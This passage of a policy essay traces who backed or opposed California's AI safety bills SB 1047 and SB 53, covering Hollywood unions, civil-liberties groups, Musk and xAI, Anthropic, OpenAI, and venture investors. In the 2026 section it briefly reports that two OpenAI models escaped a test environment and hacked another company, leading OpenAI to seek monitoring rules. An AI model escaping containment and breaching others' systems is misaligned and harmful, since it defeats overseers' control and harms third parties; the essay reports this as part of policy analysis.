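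Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed SB 1047, thought even this was too generous. Alexander quotes him as writing that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them dismissed it, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI". The comedian Adam Conover partly fits this description. He said in a video supporting the bill that a lot of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. His position is more consistent than Ball allowed, because SB 1047 also covered people misusing models for weapons and cyberattacks, and someone can worry about those without expecting machines to rebel. George said he was not afraid of AI and wanted guardrails on it.

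Conover's complaint about billionaires was also the most widely shared. McKay urged Newsom not to "cave to Big Tech". Ruffalo said in a video reported by the Daily Dot that AI could aid terrorists and steal jobs, and asked the governor not to "bow to the billionaires". In their joint letter, the artists contrasted everyone's wellbeing with that of "a few Silicon Valley giants". Outside Hollywood, Nunes told The Verge that NOW saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies to account. A wish to restrain these companies probably best explains the breadth of the support, because people could share it whether they feared extinction or thought it was science fiction, and even if the bill was not closely linked to their own trade.

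The actors' individual statements call for some caution because the campaign helped produce them. A campaign web page, *Help spread the word!*, asked creators and influencers to record short videos and offered them talking points or a draft script. The videos may still be sincere, but their wording is a poor guide to what each person had concluded independently. The joint letter may be better evidence. An anonymous source in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote it.

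The actors' influence over Newsom may also explain their involvement, though it better explains why the campaign wanted them than why they joined. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and several signatories had publicly supported him during the 2021 recall attempt. The artists mentioned this support themselves: "We are your supporters. We voted for you." Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, a lot "depends on who the last person on the call was". So it made sense for the campaign to recruit callers he would listen to.

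It is harder to argue that the union backed SB 1047 to gain leverage for its own bills. While the replica bills were pending, the union needed the governor's signature, and asking him to sign a far more controversial bill could easily have annoyed him. After he signed the replica bills, the union no longer needed leverage for them.

According to The Verge's source, some celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that people would assume he had done everything they wanted, and then vetoing SB 1047. He vetoed it five days after the artists' letter. But most governors would sign a bill that had passed the Senate 37–1 with a powerful union behind it, so the signing is little evidence of his intentions. The same source said that many other celebrities still trusted him to do the right thing.

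### The civil-liberties groups

Two groups on the June 2024 register, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Oakland Privacy, took the position "support if amended". EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, had asked in a 26 March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee for the bill to focus on CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The label is misleading in EFF's case because that amendment would have removed most of what the bill's other supporters and opponents were arguing about.

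EFF (2024) objected most strongly to vague wording. The March text counted it as a safety incident if a model engaged in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without a user's request, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". The list of dangerous capabilities ended with other threats "of comparable severity", and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and how. EFF argued that if nobody could tell what the law required, only the richest companies could afford to comply.

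The March text also created criminal penalties for developers whose safety assurances turned out to be wrong. EFF agreed that assessing risks should be standard practice, but thought this would punish people for failing to predict the future, especially as developers cannot control what others do with a released model. It used an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, but its text is that of an ordinary email. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

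The example works well against a duty to prevent every misuse. It is less convincing against SB 1047, which addressed mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Instructions for making a biological weapon look much less like harmless text than an email about a deadline does.

EFF's privacy objection was to specific requirements in the bill. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to collect information about certain customers, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. They would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's model. EFF feared this would give the government control over models people were using for lawful purposes. It also thought the focus on long-term catastrophe distracted from harms AI was already causing, an objection that could not have been resolved by redrafting the safety rules.

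Later amendments addressed some of these complaints. They had removed the phrase "sustained sequence" by June, and in August they removed the requirement to certify safety under penalty of perjury. The customer checks and the catch-all category of comparable harms remained in the final text. EFF's view of that text is unclear, and the September 2025 register for SB 53 lists EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent. SB 53 meets several of EFF's demands, since it has no customer checks or criminal penalties and keeps CalCompute, but it focuses even more exclusively on catastrophe than SB 1047 did.

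Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, moved from "support if amended" on SB 1047 to support for SB 53. The Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis gives no reasons for the first position, but given what the group works on, it plausibly objected to the customer records. Wiener introduced SB 53 without them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis lists Oakland Privacy as a supporter, when the bill still consisted of CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The group was still listed in September, after Wiener had added the transparency rules.

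### Where the groups stood on SB 53

The table shows the main groups' positions on SB 1047 and SB 53. The SB 53 column relies mainly on the September 2025 register of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Registered support by June | Registered support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Support, according to the sponsors | Registered support; signed a joint letter |
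| Iron Workers | Registered support in April | Registered support; signed a joint letter |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom | Not on the register |
| NOW and Fund Her | Letters to Newsom | Not on the register |
| Latino Community Foundation | Registered support by June | Not on the register |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not on the register |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Registered support |
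| Common Sense Media | Not on the June register or the sponsors' final list | Registered support; signed a joint letter |

Unions outside Hollywood barely changed their position. On 7 August 2025 the labour federation and the Iron Workers signed a joint letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Encode (2025) published. The letter does not mention jobs. The signatories argued that SB 53 put the recommendations of Newsom's own working group into law, that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily, and that its costs to the state would be small next to the harm it might prevent. The committee deals with costs, which partly explains the emphasis, but the unions were evidently willing to sign a letter that framed the issue as AI safety groups do.

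Unions had a modest interest in CalCompute. SB 53 gives "impacted workforce labor organizations" three of the fourteen seats on the body that will plan the cluster, and the plan must consider how to give priority to the state's existing public employees. That would appeal to SEIU, which represents many of them. But these provisions can't fully explain SEIU's support, because SEIU California was already supporting SB 1047 in June 2024, when the bill's text reserved no places for unions among CalCompute's planners.

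The bill that the unions endorsed in August was stronger than the one that passed. It required third-party audits from 2030 and protected contractors who reported dangers, but amendments in early September removed both provisions. Unions might be expected to object to the loss of contractor protections in particular. They remained on the register of supporters, but it was published within a week of the amendments, so their listing does not show that they were happy with the final text.

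SAG-AFTRA's absence from the same register is weak evidence of its position, because the union was also missing from the June 2024 register for SB 1047 and supported that bill publicly only once it had reached Newsom. In 2025 the governor had SB 53 for six days. The union does not seem to have issued a public statement for or against the bill in that time, and there was no second artists' letter on the scale of the first. In October the union praised Newsom for signing SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

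SAG-AFTRA is very unlikely to have opposed SB 53 in 2025. Its president by then was Sean Astin, who had signed the artists' letter in 2024 and sent Newsom his own detailed letter supporting SB 1047. The union also belongs to the AFL-CIO, the national federation whose California branch supported SB 53, although a federation's position does not commit each of its members. Perhaps the union saw less need to campaign for a milder bill that the governor looked likely to sign, or perhaps nobody asked it to. Similar explanations could apply to NOW and Fund Her, which had also written to the governor in support of SB 1047. The Latino Community Foundation, unlike these groups, had registered its support in 2024, but it gave no public reason for not doing so for SB 53.

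Several children's safety groups joined the debate over SB 53. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families and lobbies on children's use of technology, signed the August letter. The September register also lists Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Parents Television and Media Council and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego. None of these four groups was on the June 2024 register for SB 1047.

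Their concerns matched SB 53 about as loosely as the actors' concerns had matched SB 1047. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide falls far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The link between the two causes was a comparison with social media, which NOW and Fund Her had also drawn the year before. While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, the Center for Digital Democracy, Tech Oversight California and other advocacy groups wrote to him that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged, StateScoop reported. This argument is a natural one for parents' groups, which have spent years seeking rules for products that children already use. It supports acting early on AI, but does little to show whether publishing safety frameworks is the right action.

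Common Sense Media was also campaigning that autumn for AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. In the group's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*, its founder, James Steyer, named three young people whose deaths were among the first reported to involve AI. Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed AB 1064. In 2024, he had signed the bills about actors' own work but vetoed SB 1047, the broader bill that actors had also supported.

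## Elon Musk and the companies that build frontier models

Unlike the unions and film stars who backed SB 1047, the companies that train frontier models would have had to comply with it, and they disagreed about both bills. Anthropic came close to supporting SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, and in 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom for an easier way to satisfy state rules of the kind SB 53 proposed. Musk backed SB 1047 but seems to have taken no public position on SB 53.

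### Musk's endorsement

On 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly passed SB 1047, Musk posted on X that California "should probably pass" it. He said this was "a tough call" that would upset some people, and that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, as he would for any technology that might endanger the public. He did not discuss the bill's provisions. In *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, Hetzner (2024) noted that the bill would probably affect Musk's own business, since xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

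Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what AI might do, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Dan Hendrycks, the safety adviser at Musk's company xAI, was also a well-informed advocate of the bill.

Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* suggested that Musk's motives might be more complicated, since he had kept building his own AI after calling for the pause, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals. The policy analyst Adam Thierer complained that Musk had spent a decade evading the federal regulators of self-driving cars. These are fair objections to Musk's portrayal of himself as a consistent supporter of regulation. But they do not show that he was insincere about SB 1047, because someone can believe that an industry needs rules and still refuse to slow down while competitors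 carry on.

The other suspicion is that Musk endorsed SB 1047 because of his feud with OpenAI. He had fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company twice. OpenAI came out against the bill five days before Musk's post, which gave him a chance to look more responsible than Altman by writing two sentences. This may well have affected the timing, but it does not explain the endorsement itself well, because the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on OpenAI.

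SB 1047 might have applied to xAI sooner than to most other companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that by October 2025 only a few models, including xAI's, had passed the computation threshold used in both bills.

Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, joked that Musk had left California and then supported a law that would hurt the state. But xAI was still based there, and the bill would have covered it even if it had moved its headquarters. Musk probably meant what he wrote. The bill would have burdened his own company, and he hedged his endorsement in a way that people seldom do when they are trying to gain an advantage over a rival.

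His company's later conduct is harder to reconcile with support for regulation. In the week Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported from company documents, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, that xAI had published a safety policy in August 2025 and then violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Once SB 53 took effect, a large developer that broke its own published framework could be fined.

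xAI also went to court over a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In late December 2025, days before it took effect, xAI sued to block it, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company relied on the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, and on the First, which limits the government's power to compel speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported the order).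 A month later xAI sued Colorado over that state's AI Act, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes.

The California suit is only indirect evidence of what xAI thinks of SB 53. AB 2013 is about training data and has little to do with catastrophes, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The free-speech argument applies more directly, since SB 53 also makes companies publish things they might prefer not to. Musk's post is therefore evidence only of his position on SB 1047 in one week of 2024, not of general support for California's AI laws by him or xAI.

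### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's position took longer to develop and is much better documented. In a letter on 23 July 2024, Anthropic told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a written plan for managing catastrophic risk, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. The company already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had found it a reasonable burden for a company that could afford to train a covered model.

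Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The July text required a developer's tests to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and let the state sue for large penalties if the developer's protocol fell short, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write such standards. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no experience of building these models might do worse, and could lock the industry into bad practices.

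Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. A developer would have to publish a protocol, but could decide what went into it. The state could penalise the developer for failing to publish or follow the protocol, for lying about it, or for creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic argued that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't blame the laptop's maker, who could not have prevented it, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse.

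The obvious weakness of this proposal is that liability works only on companies that expect to be around to pay and that take the risk seriously beforehand. The letter presented it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### The August amendments

In mid-August 2024, as the bill left the Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted several of the changes. The table shows how the final version of SB 1047, and later SB 53, handled nine of Anthropic's requests.

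| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only publication, compliance and honesty, or act on imminent danger | Mostly met: no fines without harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek injunctions under the whole act | Met |
| Weigh the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Met | No such rule |
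| Drop the new Frontier Model Division | Met, though a new board and an existing agency took over some of its work | Met |
| Drop uniform pricing rules | Met | Met |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Not met | Met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, on narrower grounds | Not met | Met |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Met | Met |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Not met | Met |
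| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met | Met |

The legislature also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Axios described as a lower standard. Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases, where they ask whether someone behaved sensibly, so a developer could meet the standard even if its model caused harm. Another amendment protected people who adapt open-weight models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model would not count as its developer, and the original company would remain responsible. Anthropic had asked for a more generous exemption, of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

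Wiener said that the amendments did not "reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Anthropic described the new bill as "halfway" between the original and its own version. Counting the rows gives a similar result, but the rows are not equally important. Anthropic got most of what it wanted on fines, liability and the new agency, which it had presented as its main concerns, and lost on several smaller points.

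On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". In the letter, signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic said that some companies still had no safety protocol and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. It said compliance was feasible for companies like itself. It also warned that AI systems might allow serious misuse within one to three years, and that Congress would probably not act in time.

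The remaining complaints were mostly about how officials might use their powers. The Attorney General could still sue before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency would set binding rules for auditors, who would then have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic feared that audits could lose their focus on safety if the agency set these rules badly. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had recognized the burden of unnecessary rules too late.

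Anthropic's letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said it was not an endorsement. The letter was still useful to supporters because opponents had been saying that no company could operate under the bill, and Anthropic, one of the few companies it would cover, said that it could.

### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright. It still preferred federal rules, but said that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It said it preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because the new bill relied on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

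That description is harsh for the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom in 2024, and it fits the July 2024 text better. The final bill did contain some technical mandates, such as the ability to shut a model down, but Anthropic itself had told Newsom in a letter that the details of the safety protocols were "up to" the companies.

Anthropic also argued that, without a law, companies building ever more powerful models might have growing reasons to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with competitors. SB 53 would hold them all to practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted in some form. Anthropic stood to gain from this, since it would not have to change much and its less careful rivals would, but its argument may still be correct.

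SB 53 met eight of the nine requests in the table. Newsom's working group and the trade associations were pushing in the same direction, so this does not prove that Anthropic dictated the bill. The missing item was incentives to make safety plans effective, which Anthropic had listed in August 2024 as one of three essential elements of any law. It wrote that transparency alone could leave companies free to announce very weak plans and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that breaks its plan, but it attaches no liability to having a poor one. Anthropic's endorsement did not mention the omission.

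The company did want SB 53 to go further in other respects. It asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, warned that the computation threshold might miss some powerful models, and said that regulators should be able to update the rules. Three days earlier, amendments had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Technology will instead send recommendations to the legislature once a year.

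### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2024

Fortune (2024) reported in July that several AI companies and their leaders had asked for regulation before SB 1047, and that some of them then fought the bill. OpenAI gave the fullest explanation of why it opposed the bill.

OpenAI told Wiener in its August letter that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security. It said the expertise to deal with them was in federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the US AI Safety Institute, and that everyone's work would suffer if states competed for the same few specialists. It also argued that federal rules would help the country compete with China, whereas a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills in Congress that it supported. It said states could usefully deal with narrower matters,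 such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

The argument about expertise is serious, since California has no nuclear weapons laboratory of its own to consult; the two in the state belong to the federal government. But it applies mainly to setting and checking technical standards, and by late August the bill left most of those to the companies. In its letter, OpenAI did not say which safety duty it would object to if Congress imposed it, so the objection was hard to test and gave Wiener nothing to amend.

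Wiener agreed that Congress should regulate AI, and said he would support a strong federal law that overrode his own. But he told Bloomberg TV that Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology, citing data privacy, social media and net neutrality, and concluded that California should lead, as Hetzner reported. He and OpenAI therefore disagreed less about who should regulate than about what to do until Congress acted. Events have so far supported Wiener's position. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

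Google and Meta also sent lawmakers letters expressing concern about SB 1047, Crouse reported. Meta had a particular reason to worry, because it published the trained parameters of its main models and could not control what others did with them. Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, recommended an argument that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". He often spoke for himself, though, so his posts may not reflect the company's position.

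Microsoft does not seem to have taken its own public position on SB 1047, though it had a large stake in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta broke with their companies and asked Newsom to sign the bill.

### OpenAI's letter on state rules in 2025

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI wrote to Newsom again. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a suitable federal agency.

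OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks. Under its proposal, OpenAI would therefore have complied with California's rules almost as soon as they took effect.

There is a reasonable case for some of this, since a company that has written a long safety report for the EU gains little by writing another for California, and federal testers can use classified information that the state can't see. But neither route is equivalent to SB 53. An agreement to let a federal agency test a model need not require the company to publish anything, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

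The letter also asked the state to exempt small developers and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law that housing developers often blame for delays. It compared state AI rules to hobbling California's aerospace industry during the space race. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) said that around 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures.

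The letter does not name SB 53 or ask for a veto, so descriptions of OpenAI's position differ. The Next Web says the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, while other reports say it fought or lobbied against it. It seems fair to say OpenAI tried to weaken the bill, since the letter's proposal would have removed most of the duties for the companies that mattered most.

The law that Newsom signed contains a much smaller concession. The state can accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, an option that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls a safe harbor. A company does not qualify by signing the European code or a private agreement with a federal agency.

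After the signing, Chris Lehane, the OpenAI head of global affairs who wrote the letter, said on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin said this description was one reason he went public about what had happened to him that August.

### The subpoenas to Encode

A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to publish a full account because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Goldman (2025) reported both sides of the dispute in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

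The subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI, and subpoenas were a standard way to find out.

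Calvin said the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. He denied any link with Musk, who had not funded Encode, spoken to its staff or been behind SB 53, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that OpenAI also asked about communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to recruit Zuckerberg for a bid to take over OpenAI. Calvin answered that no such documents existed.

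Kwon's general remarks about funding do not explain why OpenAI's subpoena was so broad. The news feature *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that, besides asking about Musk, the subpoena sought all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI". That request would have covered conversations with legislators and allies that had nothing to do with Musk, at a time when OpenAI was trying to change the bill. Kwon's explanation would be fairly convincing if OpenAI had asked only about Musk, because Encode had joined the case voluntarily and Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 the year before made it at least conceivable that he would help the next bill.

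Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described similar treatment. He wrote that he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but thought there were many ways to engage productively with a bill like SB 53. The criticism therefore did not come only from people who already disliked the company, though Achiam's comments don't establish what OpenAI's lawyers intended.

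Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not replied. Free legal help had saved the group thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. A small organisation without it might well hesitate to sponsor a bill, whatever the purpose of the subpoena.

### OpenAI's turn in 2026

In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its latest model release, but OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

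In a post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Two of its models had escaped a test environment the month before and hacked another company. OpenAI wanted the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted "strengthening cybersecurity protections throughout the model-development lifecycle", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had already backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than SB 53.

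OpenAI presented this as a consistent strategy, which it called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. In 2024 it had told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that states should stick to other subjects. It still wants a national standard, but its view of what states should do has changed a great deal. The Next Web reported that Calvin found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", although he welcomed the request itself.

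### Did large developers want to shut out rivals?

Critics of AI regulation often say that large developers want it because it protects them. Unlike a startup, a big company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork over billions of dollars in revenue. The table shows where the developers stood on the bills.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk said California "should probably pass" it | No known position |
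| Anthropic | Support if amended in July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs in August | Endorsed it before the final votes |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought other routes to compliance before signing; supported it afterwards and asked for stronger rules in 2026 |
| Google | Wrote to lawmakers with concerns | Not named in the Assembly committee's September 2025 summary of positions |
| Meta | Wrote to lawmakers with concerns | Not named in the summary |
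| Microsoft | No known position | Not named in the summary |

The responses to SB 1047 fit poorly with the claim that AI companies supported regulation to protect themselves from competitors. SB 1047 was more burdensome than SB 53, so a company seeking that protection should have preferred it. Yet Google and Meta, which could most easily have absorbed the cost, objected to it, as did OpenAI, the best-known developer. The two relatively favourable responses came from Anthropic and from Elon Musk, whose company xAI was about a year old.

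Anthropic's requests are also evidence against the theory that it wanted regulation to hold back rivals. It asked for fewer duties and for a state agency to have the power to raise the thresholds, which would have exempted more of its smaller competitors. The legislature later did something similar in SB 53, raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 also doesn't obviously keep out foreign rivals. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the latest models from China's DeepSeek fell below the computation threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

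Some critics of SB 53 made nearly the opposite charge. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, argued that it gave large technology companies exactly what they wanted, because it made them disclose their safety practices without requiring any safety tests. This is more plausible, at least for Anthropic, which got most of what it asked for in 2024. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is a barrier to competition, because a law that requires little of Google will not do much to stop a startup, especially one that is exempt from most of it.

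The claim holds in a narrower form, because companies that already spend heavily on safety gain if the law makes rivals of their own size spend too. Anthropic said so fairly openly when it praised SB 53 for creating a "level playing field". The companies with the most to lose would be other large developers with weaker safety practices, rather than small newcomers.

OpenAI's 2026 proposal fits the original suspicion better. The company said that securing its models during training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a new rule would make competitors bear similar costs. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, said this could create a "moat" around established developers, but he thought the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).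 The effect would depend largely on who had to comply. If the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue line, they would cover OpenAI's largest competitors and exempt startups.

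## Venture capitalists, startups and business associations

Investors who said they were defending startups led the public campaign against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Y Combinator, the incubator run by Garry Tan, takes on very young companies, and about half of them were working on AI by June 2024, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

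Both firms entered the debate fairly late. Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported, but startups and their investors became vocal only around the time the Senate passed it in May.

### The arguments against SB 1047

In June Y Combinator sent lawmakers a letter signed by roughly 140 startups. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called it a "grassroots letter" that had come together among founders in under 48 hours, but according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, Y Combinator wrote it. Both accounts may be true, though founders have an obvious reason to sign a letter their incubator sends them.

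The letter argued that people who misuse a model, rather than its developers, should answer for the harm, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations, made the same point in *Floor Alert*, a leaflet urging legislators to vote no in August. The leaflet compared the bill to making engine makers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around one of their engines. It also gave a more relevant example, in which a stranger trains a released model further on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out.

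The best evidence for this objection came from people who supported the bill. Under the June 2024 text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made a model "covered". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that fine-tuning can change a model with far less computation. According to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning, and proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

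However, the leaflet overstated developers' liability by saying they would be "automatically liable", since the amended bill required only reasonable care. It also said that the definition of critical harm covered automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have qualified only if it caused mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

Opponents also disliked leaving so much to officials and courts. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". In its leaflet, the Chamber asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out misuse by others. A court would very probably answer yes, since reasonable care has never meant eliminating all risk. But a company cannot know in advance how much care a court will expect, and a new technology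 has little past practice to go by.

One of the Chamber's objections did lead to a change in the bill. Early versions let a developer exempt a model by determining, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee also found the rule confusing, and removed the exemption in June. The Chamber probably hadn't wanted this change, which meant that every covered model needed a safety plan.

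The predictions of economic damage were weaker. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on a California Chamber of Commerce website, concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or move away, but did not estimate how many companies or jobs would be affected. Its claim that startups could not be sure the bill wouldn't apply to them rested on a question-and-answer page published by Andreessen Horowitz. It also described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32% increase, when the correct figure is 132%.

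On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Its letter warned that compliance costs and liability would push AI development out of California, and repeated a sentence from the Chamber's leaflet almost word for word (NVCA 2024). Legislators and the governor were therefore hearing fewer independent opinions than letters, though opponents were entitled to share material, and the bill's supporters surely did so too.

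The more persuasive argument about startups was that SB 1047 could hurt them indirectly. Many startups build products on models that larger companies train, so they would have suffered if the bill had led those companies to release fewer models or release them later, even though it did not apply to the startups themselves. The harm would have depended on how much the bill changed the larger companies' behaviour, and those companies had already promised to do safety testing. The law firm Orrick (2024) told its clients in July that the bill was "unlikely to impact most businesses developing or using AI", and it had no obvious reason to play down their legal problems.

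### Wiener's letter and the reply from a16z

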